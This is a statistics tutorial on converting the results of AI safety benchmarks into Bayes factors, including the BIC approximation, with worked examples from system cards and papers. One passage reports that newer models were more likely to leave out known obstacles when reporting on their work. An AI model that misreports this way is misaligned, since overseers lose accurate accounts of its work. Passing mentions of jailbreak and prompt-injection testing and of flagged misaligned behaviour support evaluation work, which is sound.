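# Converting reported test statistics into Bayes factors for comparing AI models on safety benchmarks, and when the BIC approximation misleads

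## What a Bayes factor adds to a comparison of two models

A Bayes factor is a number that compares two hypotheses by how probable each makes the data. Statisticians use it alongside or instead of the more familiar p value, mainly because it can provide evidence for "no difference" as well as against it. This is useful in AI safety testing, where a company releasing a new version of a language model usually runs the new and old versions on the same safety tests and often reports that they perform about the same. Companies tend to publish only a pair of percentages and perhaps a p value or test statistic, but readers can often use these to work out at least an approximate Bayes factor without seeing the model responses.

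### A score and its noise

A safety benchmark is a set of prompts, many chosen because they tend to draw out harmful answers. The model answers each prompt, and a grader, often another language model, marks the answer as harmful or harmless. The score is the share of answers marked harmful, or the share marked harmless if the developer prefers higher scores to be better.

Suppose the old version of a model gives harmful answers to 10% of a benchmark's 400 prompts, and the new version to 8%. The new version may be safer, or the difference may be due to chance. A different 400 prompts on the same themes would have produced somewhat different percentages, and rerunning the same 400 might too, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the prompts as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool. The benchmark estimates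 a version's true score, which is its average over that pool.

The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically strays from the true score. For a proportion s on n prompts it is the square root of s(1 − s)/n, which comes to 1.5 percentage points for the old version and 1.4 for the new. To get the standard error of the difference, square both figures, add them and take the square root: 2.0 points. The observed improvement is also 2 points, so dividing it by its standard error gives a z statistic of 0.99. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from a deterioration of 2 points to an improvement of 6. (Where both versions answered the same prompts, Miller recommends working from the prompt-by-prompt differences. That usually gives a smaller standard error, since versions tend to stumble on the same prompts, but two bare percentages do not contain the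 information.)

The t statistic is the same kind of ratio, used when the analyst must estimate the spread of the scores from the sample. Its reference curve has slightly heavier tails, which hardly matters with hundreds of prompts. The F statistic comes from analysis of variance and divides the variation between groups by the variation within them. With only two versions to compare, F equals t squared.

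All of these account only for sampling noise. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested one grading model with twelve differently worded sets of instructions, and the harmful-response rate of one tested model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. If a developer changes the grader's instructions between two releases, the scores may move for that reason alone, and no statistic computed from them will reveal it.

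### Why a large p value does not show sameness

The null hypothesis, H0, is that the two versions have the same true score. The p value is the probability, if H0 is true, of a test statistic at least as far from zero as the one observed. For z = 0.99 it is 0.32, so about one in three comparisons between equally safe versions would show a gap at least this large. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so this one is not.

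The observed improvement of 2 points lies exactly halfway between no improvement and an improvement of 4, so the data fit a true 4-point improvement just as well as they fit H0. The result therefore does not show "no change", and a true 4-point improvement would cut the harmful rate by some 40%. The p value does not reflect this equal fit, because its calculation assumes H0 and uses no other true difference.

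Small tests make the problem worse. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023) point out in *Replication of "null results"* that a study with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of some assumed size, will still miss that effect one time in five. Studies with lower power miss it more often, so anyone who wants a non-significant result can nearly guarantee one by collecting very little data.

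In May 2026, for example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) described the new model as "comparable (i.e., not statistically significantly different)" to its predecessor in every category of disallowed content except gore and sexual content. The "comparable" categories included hate, where the share of unsafe answers rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, and extremism, where it rose from zero to 5.7%. The August card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), defines "comparable" the same way, and there the unsafe share on extremism rose from 5.7% to 9.4%.

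OpenAI doesn't give prompt counts with these scores, but every extremism score in the two tables matches a multiple of 1/53 to three decimal places, so the set may well contain only 53 prompts. If so, unsafe answers rose from zero to three in the May result. OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which ignores prompts where both versions got the same mark and treats the rest like tosses of a fair coin. Three changes, all for the worse, give p = 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25, and five give p = 0.06. Because the old version gave no unsafe answers, the new one would have needed to give six, or 11% of the set, for the change to be significant.

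OpenAI deserves credit for explaining accurately what it means by "comparable", but a reader who skips the explanation will conclude more than the test supports. The practice continues with newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) dismisses a worse score on hateful image prompts as not statistically significant. The same card is more careful about alignment tests, warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

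Equivalence testing offers a remedy within conventional statistics. The analyst fixes a margin in advance and declares two versions equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval falls inside it. For the 400-prompt example, that interval runs from −1.3 to +5.3 points, so the developer could claim equivalence only by treating a 5-point change as negligible. Equivalence testing gives a yes-or-no result for a chosen margin, whereas the Bayes factor measures how far the data favour one hypothesis over the other.

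### The Bayes factor

H0 needs a rival. The alternative hypothesis, H1, is that the two versions' true scores differ. The Bayes factor for H0 over H1 is

BF01 = probability of the data under H0 ÷ probability of the data under H1

A BF01 of 5 means that the data are five times as probable if the versions are equally safe as they are if the versions differ. Its reciprocal, BF10, measures the evidence for a difference, so a BF01 of 1/5 is a BF10 of 5. Values near 1 favour neither hypothesis. As *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019) explains for comparisons of language systems, the Bayes factor allows "accept", "reject" and "undecided", whereas a p value can never lead to accepting a hypothesis.

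*Statistical methods for linguistic research* (2016) calculates a Bayes factor for a coin that comes up heads twice in five tosses. H0 is that the coin is fair, and H1 is that it lands heads 80% of the time. Two heads can fall in ten orders, so the probability of the result is 10 × 0.5⁵ = 0.31 under H0 and 10 × 0.8² × 0.2³ = 0.05 under H1. Dividing the unrounded figures gives a BF01 of 6.1.

To turn this into a belief about the coin, a reader has to supply a starting point:

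posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Prior odds are the odds on H0 against H1 before seeing the data, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Someone who began at even odds now has odds of 6.1 to 1 that the coin is fair, a probability of 6.1/7.1, or 86%. Someone who began at 4 to 1 against fairness ends up at about 1.5 to 1 in favor, or 60%. They still disagree about the coin, but they can agree that the tosses multiplied the odds by 6.1. This is a good reason for a safety report to publish the Bayes factor and let readers supply their own prior odds.

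The Bayes factor depends on what H1 predicts. Suppose the suspected bias is the other way, with heads 40% of the time. Two heads in five then has a probability of 0.35 under H1, and BF01 drops to 0.9, slightly against the fair coin. The p value for fairness is 1 in both cases, since two heads is as close to an even split as five tosses allow. *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers, 2026) gives an example with a low p value. Five heads in five tosses has a one-sided p value of 0.03, which suggests the coin is not fair. The run is 32 times as likely with a two-headed coin as with a fair one. But it is only 1.17 times as likely if the tosser has a slight tendency to produce heads, so the tosses provide almost no evidence for that hypothesis over a fair coin.

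A Bayes factor compares the null hypothesis with a rival, so it can distinguish non-significant results that support no effect from those that are uninformative. Pawel and colleagues reanalysed 15 effects from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, a large effort to repeat published experiments. All 15 had been recorded as null results, and the project had counted 11 as successfully replicated because neither the original study nor the repeat was significant. Only one of the 15 had a BF01 above 3 in both studies (5 and 4.1), which is real support for no effect. Another pair, also counted as a success, had tiny samples and Bayes factors very close to 1, so it provided almost no evidence either way.

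One objection is that H0 is never strictly true, since nobody expects a retrained model to have exactly the same harmful-response rate as before. H0 is best read as an approximation of "any change is too small to notice with this benchmark", and an analyst who would rather not use that approximation can replace H0 with a range of small differences. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* does this in one example, where the null hypothesis is a difference of less than one percentage point and the Bayes factor is very close to 1.

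### Why H1 needs a prior on the difference

Unlike "the coin lands heads 80% of the time", the hypothesis "the two versions differ" doesn't make a definite prediction, because it doesn't specify how large the difference is. To compute the probability of the data under H1, analysts first need a prior on the difference, which is a distribution that gives more weight to the true differences they find more plausible. The probability of the data under H1 is then the average of its probability under each possible difference, weighted by the prior.

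The coin example shows the effect of averaging. If H1 allows any chance of heads from 0 to 1, with all values equally plausible, then every count from zero to five heads has probability 1/6. BF01 for two heads is therefore 0.31 ÷ 1/6, or 1.9. H1 gives two heads a lower average probability because it spreads more of its probability over counts that did not occur.

The choice of prior matters for testing even when there is plenty of data, although it then generally has little effect on estimation. In the 400-prompt example, suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation that sets how large a change we expect under H1. The table shows how the best estimate of the improvement (assuming H1) and the Bayes factor change as the prior gets wider.

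| Standard deviation of the prior (points) | Estimated improvement under H1 (points) | BF01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 6.1 |

As the prior widens beyond 5 points, the estimate barely changes, but the Bayes factor more than triples. The wide prior gives weight to changes of 20 or 30 points, which the data rule out. Those values have almost no effect on the estimate, but they lower the average likelihood under H1. Widening the prior further would increase BF01 without limit and leave the estimate at 2.0.

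The bottom row is also the least sensible, because a version that fails on one prompt in ten cannot improve by 20 points. Yet its prior gives the strongest evidence for "about the same", so a developer could manufacture such evidence by being vague about H1. Pawel and colleagues want subject experts to choose the prior before collecting the data, and call this choice the main challenge with Bayes factors. Quick conversions, such as the one based on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), have a prior built in, even though the user doesn't choose one.

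### Putting the number into words

*Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research* (Raftery, 1995) offers a widely used set of verbal labels for Bayes factors, for readers who want a word as well as a number. The middle column converts each range of Bayes factors into the probability of the favoured hypothesis, assuming even prior odds.

| Bayes factor | Probability from even odds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
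| 1 to 3 | 50–75% | weak |
| 3 to 20 | 75–95% | positive |
| 20 to 150 | 95–99% | strong |
| above 150 | above 99% | very strong |

The scale applies to BF01 for evidence of sameness and to BF10 for evidence of a difference. On this scale, the 400-prompt comparison gives weak evidence for sameness under the 5-point prior and positive evidence for it under the 10-point prior.

The cut-offs are conventions, and the strength of evidence doesn't jump at 3 or 20. StatLect's *Jeffreys scale* lists a different scheme with boundaries at 3, 10, 30 and 100, so a Bayes factor of 15 is "strong" there but only "positive" on Raftery's scale. *Statistical methods for linguistic research* describes the 6.1 from the coin tosses as weak evidence, although it counts as "positive" on Raftery's scale. If a report gives only the label, readers can't tell which scale it used.

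## Recovering a test statistic from a published safety result

Most conversions to a Bayes factor start from a z or t statistic, but developers rarely report one. Most often they report only two percentages, and sometimes a difference with an interval or a p value, so the reader has to reconstruct the statistic. How accurately the reader can do this depends largely on whether both versions answered the same prompts and whether the published figures account for that.

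Suppose a developer runs two versions of a model on the same 400 prompts. The old version responds harmfully to 32 of them (8%) and the new version to 20 (5%). The prompts fall into four groups, depending on whether each version responded harmfully.

| | New version harmful | New version harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Old version harmful | 10 | 22 |
| Old version harmless | 10 | 358 |

The new version fixed 22 of the old version's failures and failed on 10 prompts that the old version had passed. These 32 prompts are the discordant pairs, on which exactly one version responded harmfully. The old version also gave 32 harmful responses in total, but this is a coincidence.

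### Paired tests

A paired test compares two model versions prompt by prompt, while an unpaired test treats their answers as if they came from separate sets of prompts.

For a paired t test, each fixed prompt scores +1, each newly failed prompt scores −1 and every other prompt scores 0. The 400 scores have a mean of 0.03, which is the 3-point improvement, and a standard deviation of 0.282. The standard error is 0.282/√400 = 0.0141, so t = 0.03/0.0141 = 2.13 and p = 0.034.

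McNemar's test, which OpenAI used for its "comparable" verdicts, gives nearly the same result using only the discordant pairs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) gives the statistic as (b − c)²/(b + c), where b and c count the discordant pairs in each direction. Here the statistic is 12²/32 = 4.5, and its square root is z = 2.12.

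The exact form of McNemar's test replaces the bell curve with the probability that 32 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 22 to 10, which is 0.0501. This is higher than the t test's 0.034 mostly because the exact test counts the full probability of a 22–10 split, while the smooth curve behind the t test in effect counts only half of it. Counting half in the exact test would give 0.035. On the same data, then, the improvement is statistically significant at the 0.05 level by the t test but narrowly not by the exact test.

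### Working back from the printed figures

The developer could publish this comparison in any of these forms.

| Printed result | Calculation | z or t |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 points, standard error 1.41 | 3.0 ÷ 1.41 | 2.13 |
| 3.0 points, 95% interval 0.2 to 5.8 | 3.0 ÷ (5.6 ÷ 3.92) | 2.10 |
| F(1, 399) = 4.54 | √4.54 | 2.13 |
| Paired t test, p = 0.034 | z with 0.017 in each tail | 2.12 |
| Exact McNemar test, p = 0.050 | z with 0.025 in each tail | 1.96 |
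| 8% and 5% of 400 prompts | 3.0 ÷ 1.74 | 1.72 |

The second row divides the full width of the 95% interval by 3.92, which is twice 1.96. For a 90% interval, the divisor is 3.29. Developers also write results as "3.0 ± 1.4" without explaining the second number. If 1.4 is a standard error, z is 2.1, but if it is half the width of a 95% interval, z is 4.2.

Intervals around a ratio are lopsided, so they need to be converted to logarithms first. Suppose the developer reports that harmful responses fell to 0.625 times their old rate, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 1.07. The natural logarithms of these numbers are −0.47, −1.02 and 0.07. The interval is then 1.09 wide, so the standard error is 1.09/3.92, or 0.28, and z is about 1.7.

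The numbers in brackets after F are its degrees of freedom. The first is one less than the number of versions in the test. If it is 1, t is the square root of F. If it is larger, F tests whether three or more versions all have the same score, and the reader can't use it to compare any two of them. The reader can usually tell from the second number whether the test was paired. A paired test on 400 prompts has 399 degrees of freedom, while an unpaired test on 400 prompts per version has 798 (and would give F = 2.97 here).

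A p value doesn't show the direction of the change, so the reader has to take that from the scores. A one-sided p value also needs doubling before it is converted to z. Thresholds are much less useful than exact values, since "p < 0.05" means only that z is above 1.96 and "not significant" means only that it is below. This is a problem when a paper uses a nonsignificant result to claim that two models perform the same, because a z of 0.1 fits H0 far better than a z of 1.9 does.

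*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) reports intervals that are easy to convert into test statistics. OSGuard is a safety benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer. In one part, a guardrail model classifies 324 proposed actions as allowed, unrelated to the user's task, or unsafe. GPT 5.1 classified 63.3% of them correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 60.2% correctly. The paper gives the difference as 3.1 ± 6.2 points, where 6.2 is half the width of a 95% interval. The standard error is therefore 6.2/1.96, or 3.16, and z is 3.1/3.16, or 0.98. Because the published figures are rounded, z could be anywhere from 0.96 to 1.00.

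The interval comes from a bootstrap that redraws the 324 items with replacement 10,000 times and recalculates the difference each time. Each redraw keeps both models' judgments of an item together, so the interval is paired. The paper also gives a separate interval for each model, ±5.2 and ±5.4 points. A reader with only those would have to combine them as √(5.2² + 5.4²) = 7.5 points, which would lower z to 0.81.

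We can also estimate the number of discordant items from the paired interval. Multiplying the standard error (as a fraction) by the number of items and squaring the result gives (324 × 0.0316)², or about 105. GPT 5.1 was right on ten more items than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the discordant items must have split roughly 57 to 47 in its favor.

### When there are only two percentages

Two percentages alone don't give the overlap, the number of prompts on which both versions fail. Without it, the usual fallback is the unpaired calculation. For the 8% and 5% above, the standard error is √(0.08 × 0.92/400 + 0.05 × 0.95/400), or 1.74 points. That gives a z of 1.72 and a p value of 0.085, compared with 0.034 for the paired t test on the same answers.

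The unpaired figure would be right if each version had answered its own 400 prompts. Since they answered the same ones, the reader can at least work out the range of possible values. If both versions fail on a prompts, there are 32 + 20 − 2a discordant pairs, and McNemar's statistic is

z = (32 − 20)/√(32 + 20 − 2a)

The overlap can't be below zero, and it can't exceed the new version's 20 failures.

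| Both versions fail | Fixed | Newly failed | z | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 20 | 1.66 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 27 | 15 | 1.85 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 22 | 10 | 2.12 | 0.050 |
| 15 | 17 | 5 | 2.56 | 0.017 |
| 20 | 12 | 0 | 3.46 | 0.0005 |

A system card would report all five rows as "8% and 5%". In the first row, the two versions fail on entirely different prompts, and the improvement could easily be noise. In the last row, the new version fails only on prompts where the old one also failed, and the improvement is hard to attribute to chance.

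The unpaired z of 1.72 is near the bottom of the range. This is typical when harmful responses are uncommon, because even unrelated versions would share very few failures (1.6 prompts here, on average), so the overlap can hardly be lower. Two versions of the same model probably share more failures than that, so the true z is probably higher. The unpaired calculation is cautious when a developer claims an improvement, but it favours a developer who claims that a new version is no worse, because it makes a drop in the score look more like noise than it should.

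Young's guardrail tests suggest that ignoring the pairing between models' answers can change z substantially. Young ran ten guardrail models on 1,445 prompts, and the best two got 85.3% and 82.8% right. Treating those percentages as independent samples gives a z of 1.84 and a p value of 0.07. But Young's McNemar test, which accounts for the pairing, gave a p value below 0.001, which requires a z of at least 3.29. The two models differ by about 36 correct answers, so a z that high means that exactly one of them was right on at most about 120 prompts.

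A paper's text sometimes gives the paired outcomes that its percentages omit. In the second part of OSGuard, an agent attempts 45 computer tasks with and without a guardrail. With the guardrail, unsafe completions fall from 37.8% to 33.3%, or from 17 runs to 15, and the unpaired z is 0.44. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also describe the individual changes. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe success and halted another unsafe run. It also halted one safe run, which doesn't affect the unsafe count. There are therefore two discordant pairs, both in the guardrail's favor, and the paired z is 2/√2, or 1.41.

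When there are only two discordant pairs and both favor the same model, z is 1.41, which normally corresponds to a p value of 0.16. But the exact p value is 0.5, because two equally safe models would produce this kind of match half the time. The z statistic is a poor summary of so few discordant pairs, so comparisons of rare harmful responses need different methods.

Rounding to whole percentages also adds uncertainty. With 400 prompts, "8%" could be 31, 32 or 33 and "5%" could be 19, 20 or 21, so the unpaired z could range from 1.4 to 2.0, even before accounting for overlap.

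### What developers disclose

All of this assumes the reader knows the number of prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine public documents on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dated 2023 to May 2025. Together, they reported an exact numerator and denominator for only one harm rate. None of the documents gave the information needed to judge how far the individual results depend on one another.

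The only result is in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. This figure is less clear than it looks because Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and 4 is the number of prompts, not responses. It also describes a single model, so there is no comparison to test.

Kaur describes the review as preliminary and proposes a reporting template that includes exact counts. If developers filled it in for both versions, readers could calculate a range for z like the one in the table above. They still couldn't find the exact value, because Kaur designed the template for one model at a time and it has no line for discordant pairs. Adding the number of prompts fixed and the number newly failed would let readers calculate z exactly.

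Even with full counts, a benchmark can be too small to detect a change in the harm it measures. Kaur estimates that an unpaired one-sided test on 400 prompts has only an 18.7% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Those rates correspond to four harmful responses from one model and two from the other. Even if the second model failed only on prompts where the first also failed, a paired test would raise z only to √2, or about 1.41.

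OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra postdates the documents in Kaur's review and is better in some ways. Its summary of the safety tests, that the new model is "on par with or better than" its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, is too vague to convert. But OpenAI gives a 95% interval with each model's score on a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusal training). A reader can turn both intervals into standard errors and calculate an unpaired z.

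The card also warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with its own, because policies, graders and datasets change. Anyone comparing two versions should therefore take both scores from the same card.

A statistic computed from the jailbreak scores won't show how the prompts were chosen. OpenAI generated them with attacker models instructed to break past GPT models, and says that lower scores for the older models are expected. It also built its main set of difficult conversations around cases that existing models handled badly. A new version that was no safer overall, but failed on different prompts, would look better on tests like these.

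Two percentages published without a sample size may still be enough to put a lower bound on z. OpenAI reports that the older model defended against 96.23% of prompt injection attempts, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, and that Astra defended against 99.79%. If both rates come from the same number of attempts, that number must be at least 477, because no smaller one produces both percentages after rounding. With 477 attempts, the older model would have failed 18 times and Astra once, so z would be at least 17/√19, or 3.9. More attempts would raise z. The calculation treats the attempts as independent, and a batch of similar attacks would provide less evidence.

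A test statistic is harder to recover from a ratio. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the new model received "roughly half as many flags" for more serious misaligned behavior. McNemar's z depends on how many tasks were flagged for only one model, and tasks flagged for neither have no effect on it. If no task was flagged for both models, z would be 1.8 if flags fell from 20 to 10, and 5.8 if they fell from 200 to 100.

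In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), both "performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations", though they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests are likely to become more misleading over time while the challenge grows.

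A Bayes factor wouldn't settle that dispute, which is about what the tests measure. A reader also can't tell from "similarly" how close the scores were or how many test cases they are based on. The card is more specific about at least one test of scientific ability, which asks a model to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. According to the passage quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), that test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics.

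## Turning t, F and p values into a Bayes factor with BIC

With a pocket calculator, a reader can turn a test statistic and the number of prompts into an approximate Bayes factor. The most popular method uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score for choosing between statistical models that Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. In the running example, where harmful responses fell from 32 to 20 on the same 400 prompts, the method gives a BF01 of about 2.1. This mildly favours no change, even though the improvement was statistically significant by the paired t test (p = 0.034).

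### From BIC to a Bayes factor

Each hypothesis has its own BIC:

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

Here n is the number of observations, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is the number of free parameters, those estimated from the data. L is the maximised likelihood, the probability of the data with those parameters at their best-fitting values. A better fit lowers the BIC and each extra parameter raises it by ln n, so a lower BIC is better.

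In the running example, the observations are the 400 change scores from the paired t test (+1, −1 or 0). H0 sets the mean change to zero and leaves only the spread of the scores free, so k is 1. H1 also leaves the mean free, so k is 2. H1 always fits at least as well as H0, because zero is one of the means it allows. H1 gets the lower BIC only if its gain in fit exceeds the added penalty of ln 400, or 6.0.

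A Bayes factor needs the average probability of the data under H1, weighted by the prior, whereas L is only the maximum. The two are related, though. With plenty of data, a graph of the probability of the data against the possible true differences has a narrow peak around the observed difference. The average is then roughly the height of the peak times the share of the prior that lies under it. The peak narrows in proportion to 1/√n, and the share shrinks with it. Each free parameter therefore costs a factor of about √n, which in logarithms is

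ln(probability of the data) ≈ ln L − (k/2) ln n

The right-hand side is −BIC/2. Faulkenberry (2020), in *The Pearson Bayes factor*, outlines the formal derivation, which expands the logarithm of the average around its peak and drops everything beyond the second-order term. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the prior is the unit-information prior, which carries as much information as one observation. The probability of the data under each hypothesis is thus about exp(−BIC/2), and dividing one by the other gives

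BF01 ≈ exp((BIC1 − BIC0)/2)

where BIC1 belongs to H1 and BIC0 to H0. The order of subtraction is easy to get wrong. In the statistical language R, the package bayestestR has a function, bic_to_bf, for this step. According to bayestestR's *Convert BIC indices to Bayes Factors via the BIC-approximation method*, it subtracts the other way round and returns BF10. For the running example it would print 0.48, which a reader expecting BF01 would take as evidence for a change.

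### The formula for F and t

The t test and analysis of variance assume that scores scatter normally around a mean. In that case L depends on the data only through the error sum of squares, or SSE. To get it, the analyst takes the distance between each score and the value that the hypothesis predicts, squares it and adds up the results. The best-fitting variance is SSE/n, and with that variance −2 ln L equals n ln(SSE/n) plus a constant that is the same for both hypotheses. Subtracting one BIC from the other leaves

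BIC1 − BIC0 = n ln(SSE1/SSE0) + (k1 − k0) ln n

In the running example, H0 predicts a change of zero on every prompt. The 368 unchanged prompts add nothing to the squared error and the 32 discordant pairs add 1 each, so SSE0 is 32. H1 lets the mean change vary, and its best prediction is the observed mean, 0.03. This reduces the squared error by 400 × 0.03², or 0.36, so SSE1 is 31.64, just over 1% lower than SSE0.

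| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Gain in fit: 400 × ln(31.64/32) | −4.53 |
| Penalty: ln 400 | 5.99 |
| BIC1 − BIC0 | 1.47 |
| BF01 = exp(1.47/2) | 2.1 |

Someone who started at even odds would end up 68% sure that the two versions are equally safe, which counts as weak evidence on Raftery's scale.

Papers seldom print sums of squares, so Faulkenberry (2018), in *Computing Bayes factors to measure evidence from experiments*, rewrote the formula in terms of F. The F statistic is

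F = (SS_effect/df1) ÷ (SS_error/df2)

where df1 and df2 are the two degrees of freedom in the brackets after F. SS_error is the error left over under H1, so it equals SSE1. H0 has to count the effect as error too, so SSE0 is SS_effect + SS_error. It follows that SSE0/SSE1 = 1 + F × df1/df2. H1 has df1 more parameters than H0, and substituting both facts gives

BF01 ≈ √[n^df1 × (1 + F × df1/df2)^(−n)]

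With two model versions df1 is 1 and F is t squared, so the formula becomes

BF01 ≈ √[n × (1 + t²/df2)^(−n)]

A reader could compute the Bayes factor even if a developer published only "F(1, 399) = 4.54". The bracket is 1.0114, raising it to the power −400 gives 0.0108, multiplying by 400 gives 4.33, and the square root gives a Bayes factor of 2.1. Some papers instead report partial eta squared, the share of the remaining variation that an effect explains. Partial eta squared equals 1 − SSE1/SSE0, so it can be used directly in the BIC formula.

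One of Faulkenberry's examples is a memory experiment by Borota and colleagues. People who took 200 mg of caffeine did better on a test of object memory than people who took a placebo, with 73 participants, t(71) = 2.0 and p = 0.049. The experimenters concluded that caffeine improves memory. The conversion gives

BF01 ≈ √[73 × (1 + 4/71)^(−73)] = 1.16

Faulkenberry describes this as weak evidence for the null hypothesis. A reader who started at even odds would end up giving the null a probability of only 54%.

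In a second example, Sevos and colleagues tested whether people with schizophrenia mentally simulate grasping the objects they see. In a sample of 18, the relevant effect was not significant, with F(1, 17) = 2.584 and p = 0.126, and the researchers took this as evidence that the simulation was absent. BF01 is 1.19, almost the same as in the first example. Neither sample was informative, even though one team had reported an effect and the other had reported its absence.

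*Approximating Bayes factors from minimal ANOVA summaries* (Faulkenberry, 2017) describes a similar case from research on mental arithmetic. Showing the operation sign 150 milliseconds early sped up addition significantly but not multiplication, for which F(1, 17) was 1.75 and p was 0.20. The original researchers inferred that the two operations use different mental processes. That argument requires the early sign to have no effect on multiplication, but BF01 for multiplication is only 1.76, which is weak evidence for no effect. A system card that describes two scores as "comparable" because p is above 0.05 also treats a nonsignificant result as evidence of no difference.

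### The large-sample form

With hundreds of prompts, (1 + t²/df2)^(−n) is very close to exp(−t²), and t is practically the same as z. The formula then simplifies to

BF01 ≈ √n × exp(−z²/2)

The first factor is the penalty for H1's extra parameter. The second compares how well H0 fits the data with how well the best-fitting difference does. It is 1 when the two scores are identical and falls quickly as the gap between them grows. McNemar's z for the running example is 2.12, so BF01 is 20 × 0.105, or 2.1 again. If each version had failed the same number of prompts that the other passed, z would be zero and BF01 would be 20, the highest value this formula can give for 400 prompts.

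OSGuard's comparison of two guardrail models is more decisive. With a z of 0.98 on 324 items, BF01 is 18 × exp(−0.48), or about 11. Rounding in the published figures hardly matters, because z must lie between 0.96 and 1.00, which puts BF01 between 10.9 and 11.4.

Missing information about overlap matters far more. If a developer publishes only "8% and 5% of 400 prompts", the result is consistent with a wide range of Bayes factors, calculated here with the t formula.

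| Both versions fail | Fixed | Newly failed | t | BF01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 20 | 1.67 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 27 | 15 | 1.86 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 22 | 10 | 2.13 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 17 | 5 | 2.58 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 12 | 0 | 3.51 | 0.045 |

The top row gives positive evidence that nothing changed, and the bottom row gives strong evidence of a change (BF10 = 22). The evidence in the fourth row is close to neutral, even though its exact p value, 0.017, is well below the usual threshold. The bottom row's Bayes factor is the roughest because it is based on only 12 discordant pairs.

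### Starting from a p value

When a paper gives a p value without a test statistic, the reader can convert it to z and use the large-sample form. This is a special case of a calculation that Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, devised in the 1930s. Aust and colleagues call it Jeffreys's approximate Bayes factor, or JAB:

JAB01 = exp(−z²/2) ÷ (√(2π) × SE × g)

SE is the standard error of the observed difference, and g is the height of the prior's curve at that difference.

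Under H0, the observed difference comes from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation SE. The curve's height at the observed difference is exp(−z²/2)/(√(2π) × SE). Under H1, the analyst averages the heights of such curves at the observed difference, one for each true difference that the prior allows. If SE is small compared with the width of the prior, only true differences very near the observed one contribute much, and the average is close to g. Dividing the height under H0 by g gives JAB.

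The standard error equals σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single change score. A unit-information prior centred on the observed difference has height 1/(√(2π) × σ) at that difference, so σ cancels and JAB becomes √n × exp(−z²/2). The BIC conversion is therefore JAB with one particular prior, and readers can change g to use another.

Aust and colleagues find that the approximation itself needs little data. If the unit-information prior is centred on zero instead, about five observations keep the error within 10%, except for very large effects. That calculation assumes that the estimate is normally distributed, which may not hold when only a few prompts are discordant.

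The p value must also be uncorrected. Suppose a developer tested ten categories of harm and multiplied every p value by ten, a standard way to limit false alarms. The 0.034 in the running example would be printed as 0.34, and the conversion would return a BF01 of 13 instead of 2.1. This apparently good evidence of no change would come entirely from the correction. The choice of test makes a smaller difference. On the same answers, the exact McNemar p value of 0.050 converts to a BF01 of 2.9, compared with 2.1 for the t test's p value.

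In 2022, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a psychologist and one of Aust's co-authors, proposed a shortcut that doesn't require z. Bayesian Spectacles' *From p-values to Bayes Factors with 3p√n* gives the rule in three pieces, for two-sided p values.

| p value | Approximate BF01 |
|---|---|
| up to 0.10 | 3p√n |
| above 0.10, up to 0.50 | √(pn) |
| above 0.50 | p^(1/4) × √n |

For the running example, the rule gives 3 × 0.034 × 20 ≈ 2.0. It works because 3p is close to exp(−z²/2) for p values near 0.05, and the rule's other two pieces approximate the same expression for larger p values.

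The function p_to_bf in bayestestR automates the shortcut and returns BF10. Its code, in *Convert p-values to (pseudo) Bayes Factors*, uses a different middle piece, (4/3) × p^(2/3) × √n, which leaves a smaller jump to the third piece at p = 0.50. The next table compares both versions with the large-sample form for 400 prompts, with the function's output converted to BF01.

| p value | √n × exp(−z²/2) | Wagenmakers's rule | bayestestR |
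|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.089 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.20 | 8.8 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| 0.50 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 16.8 |
| 0.80 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 18.9 |

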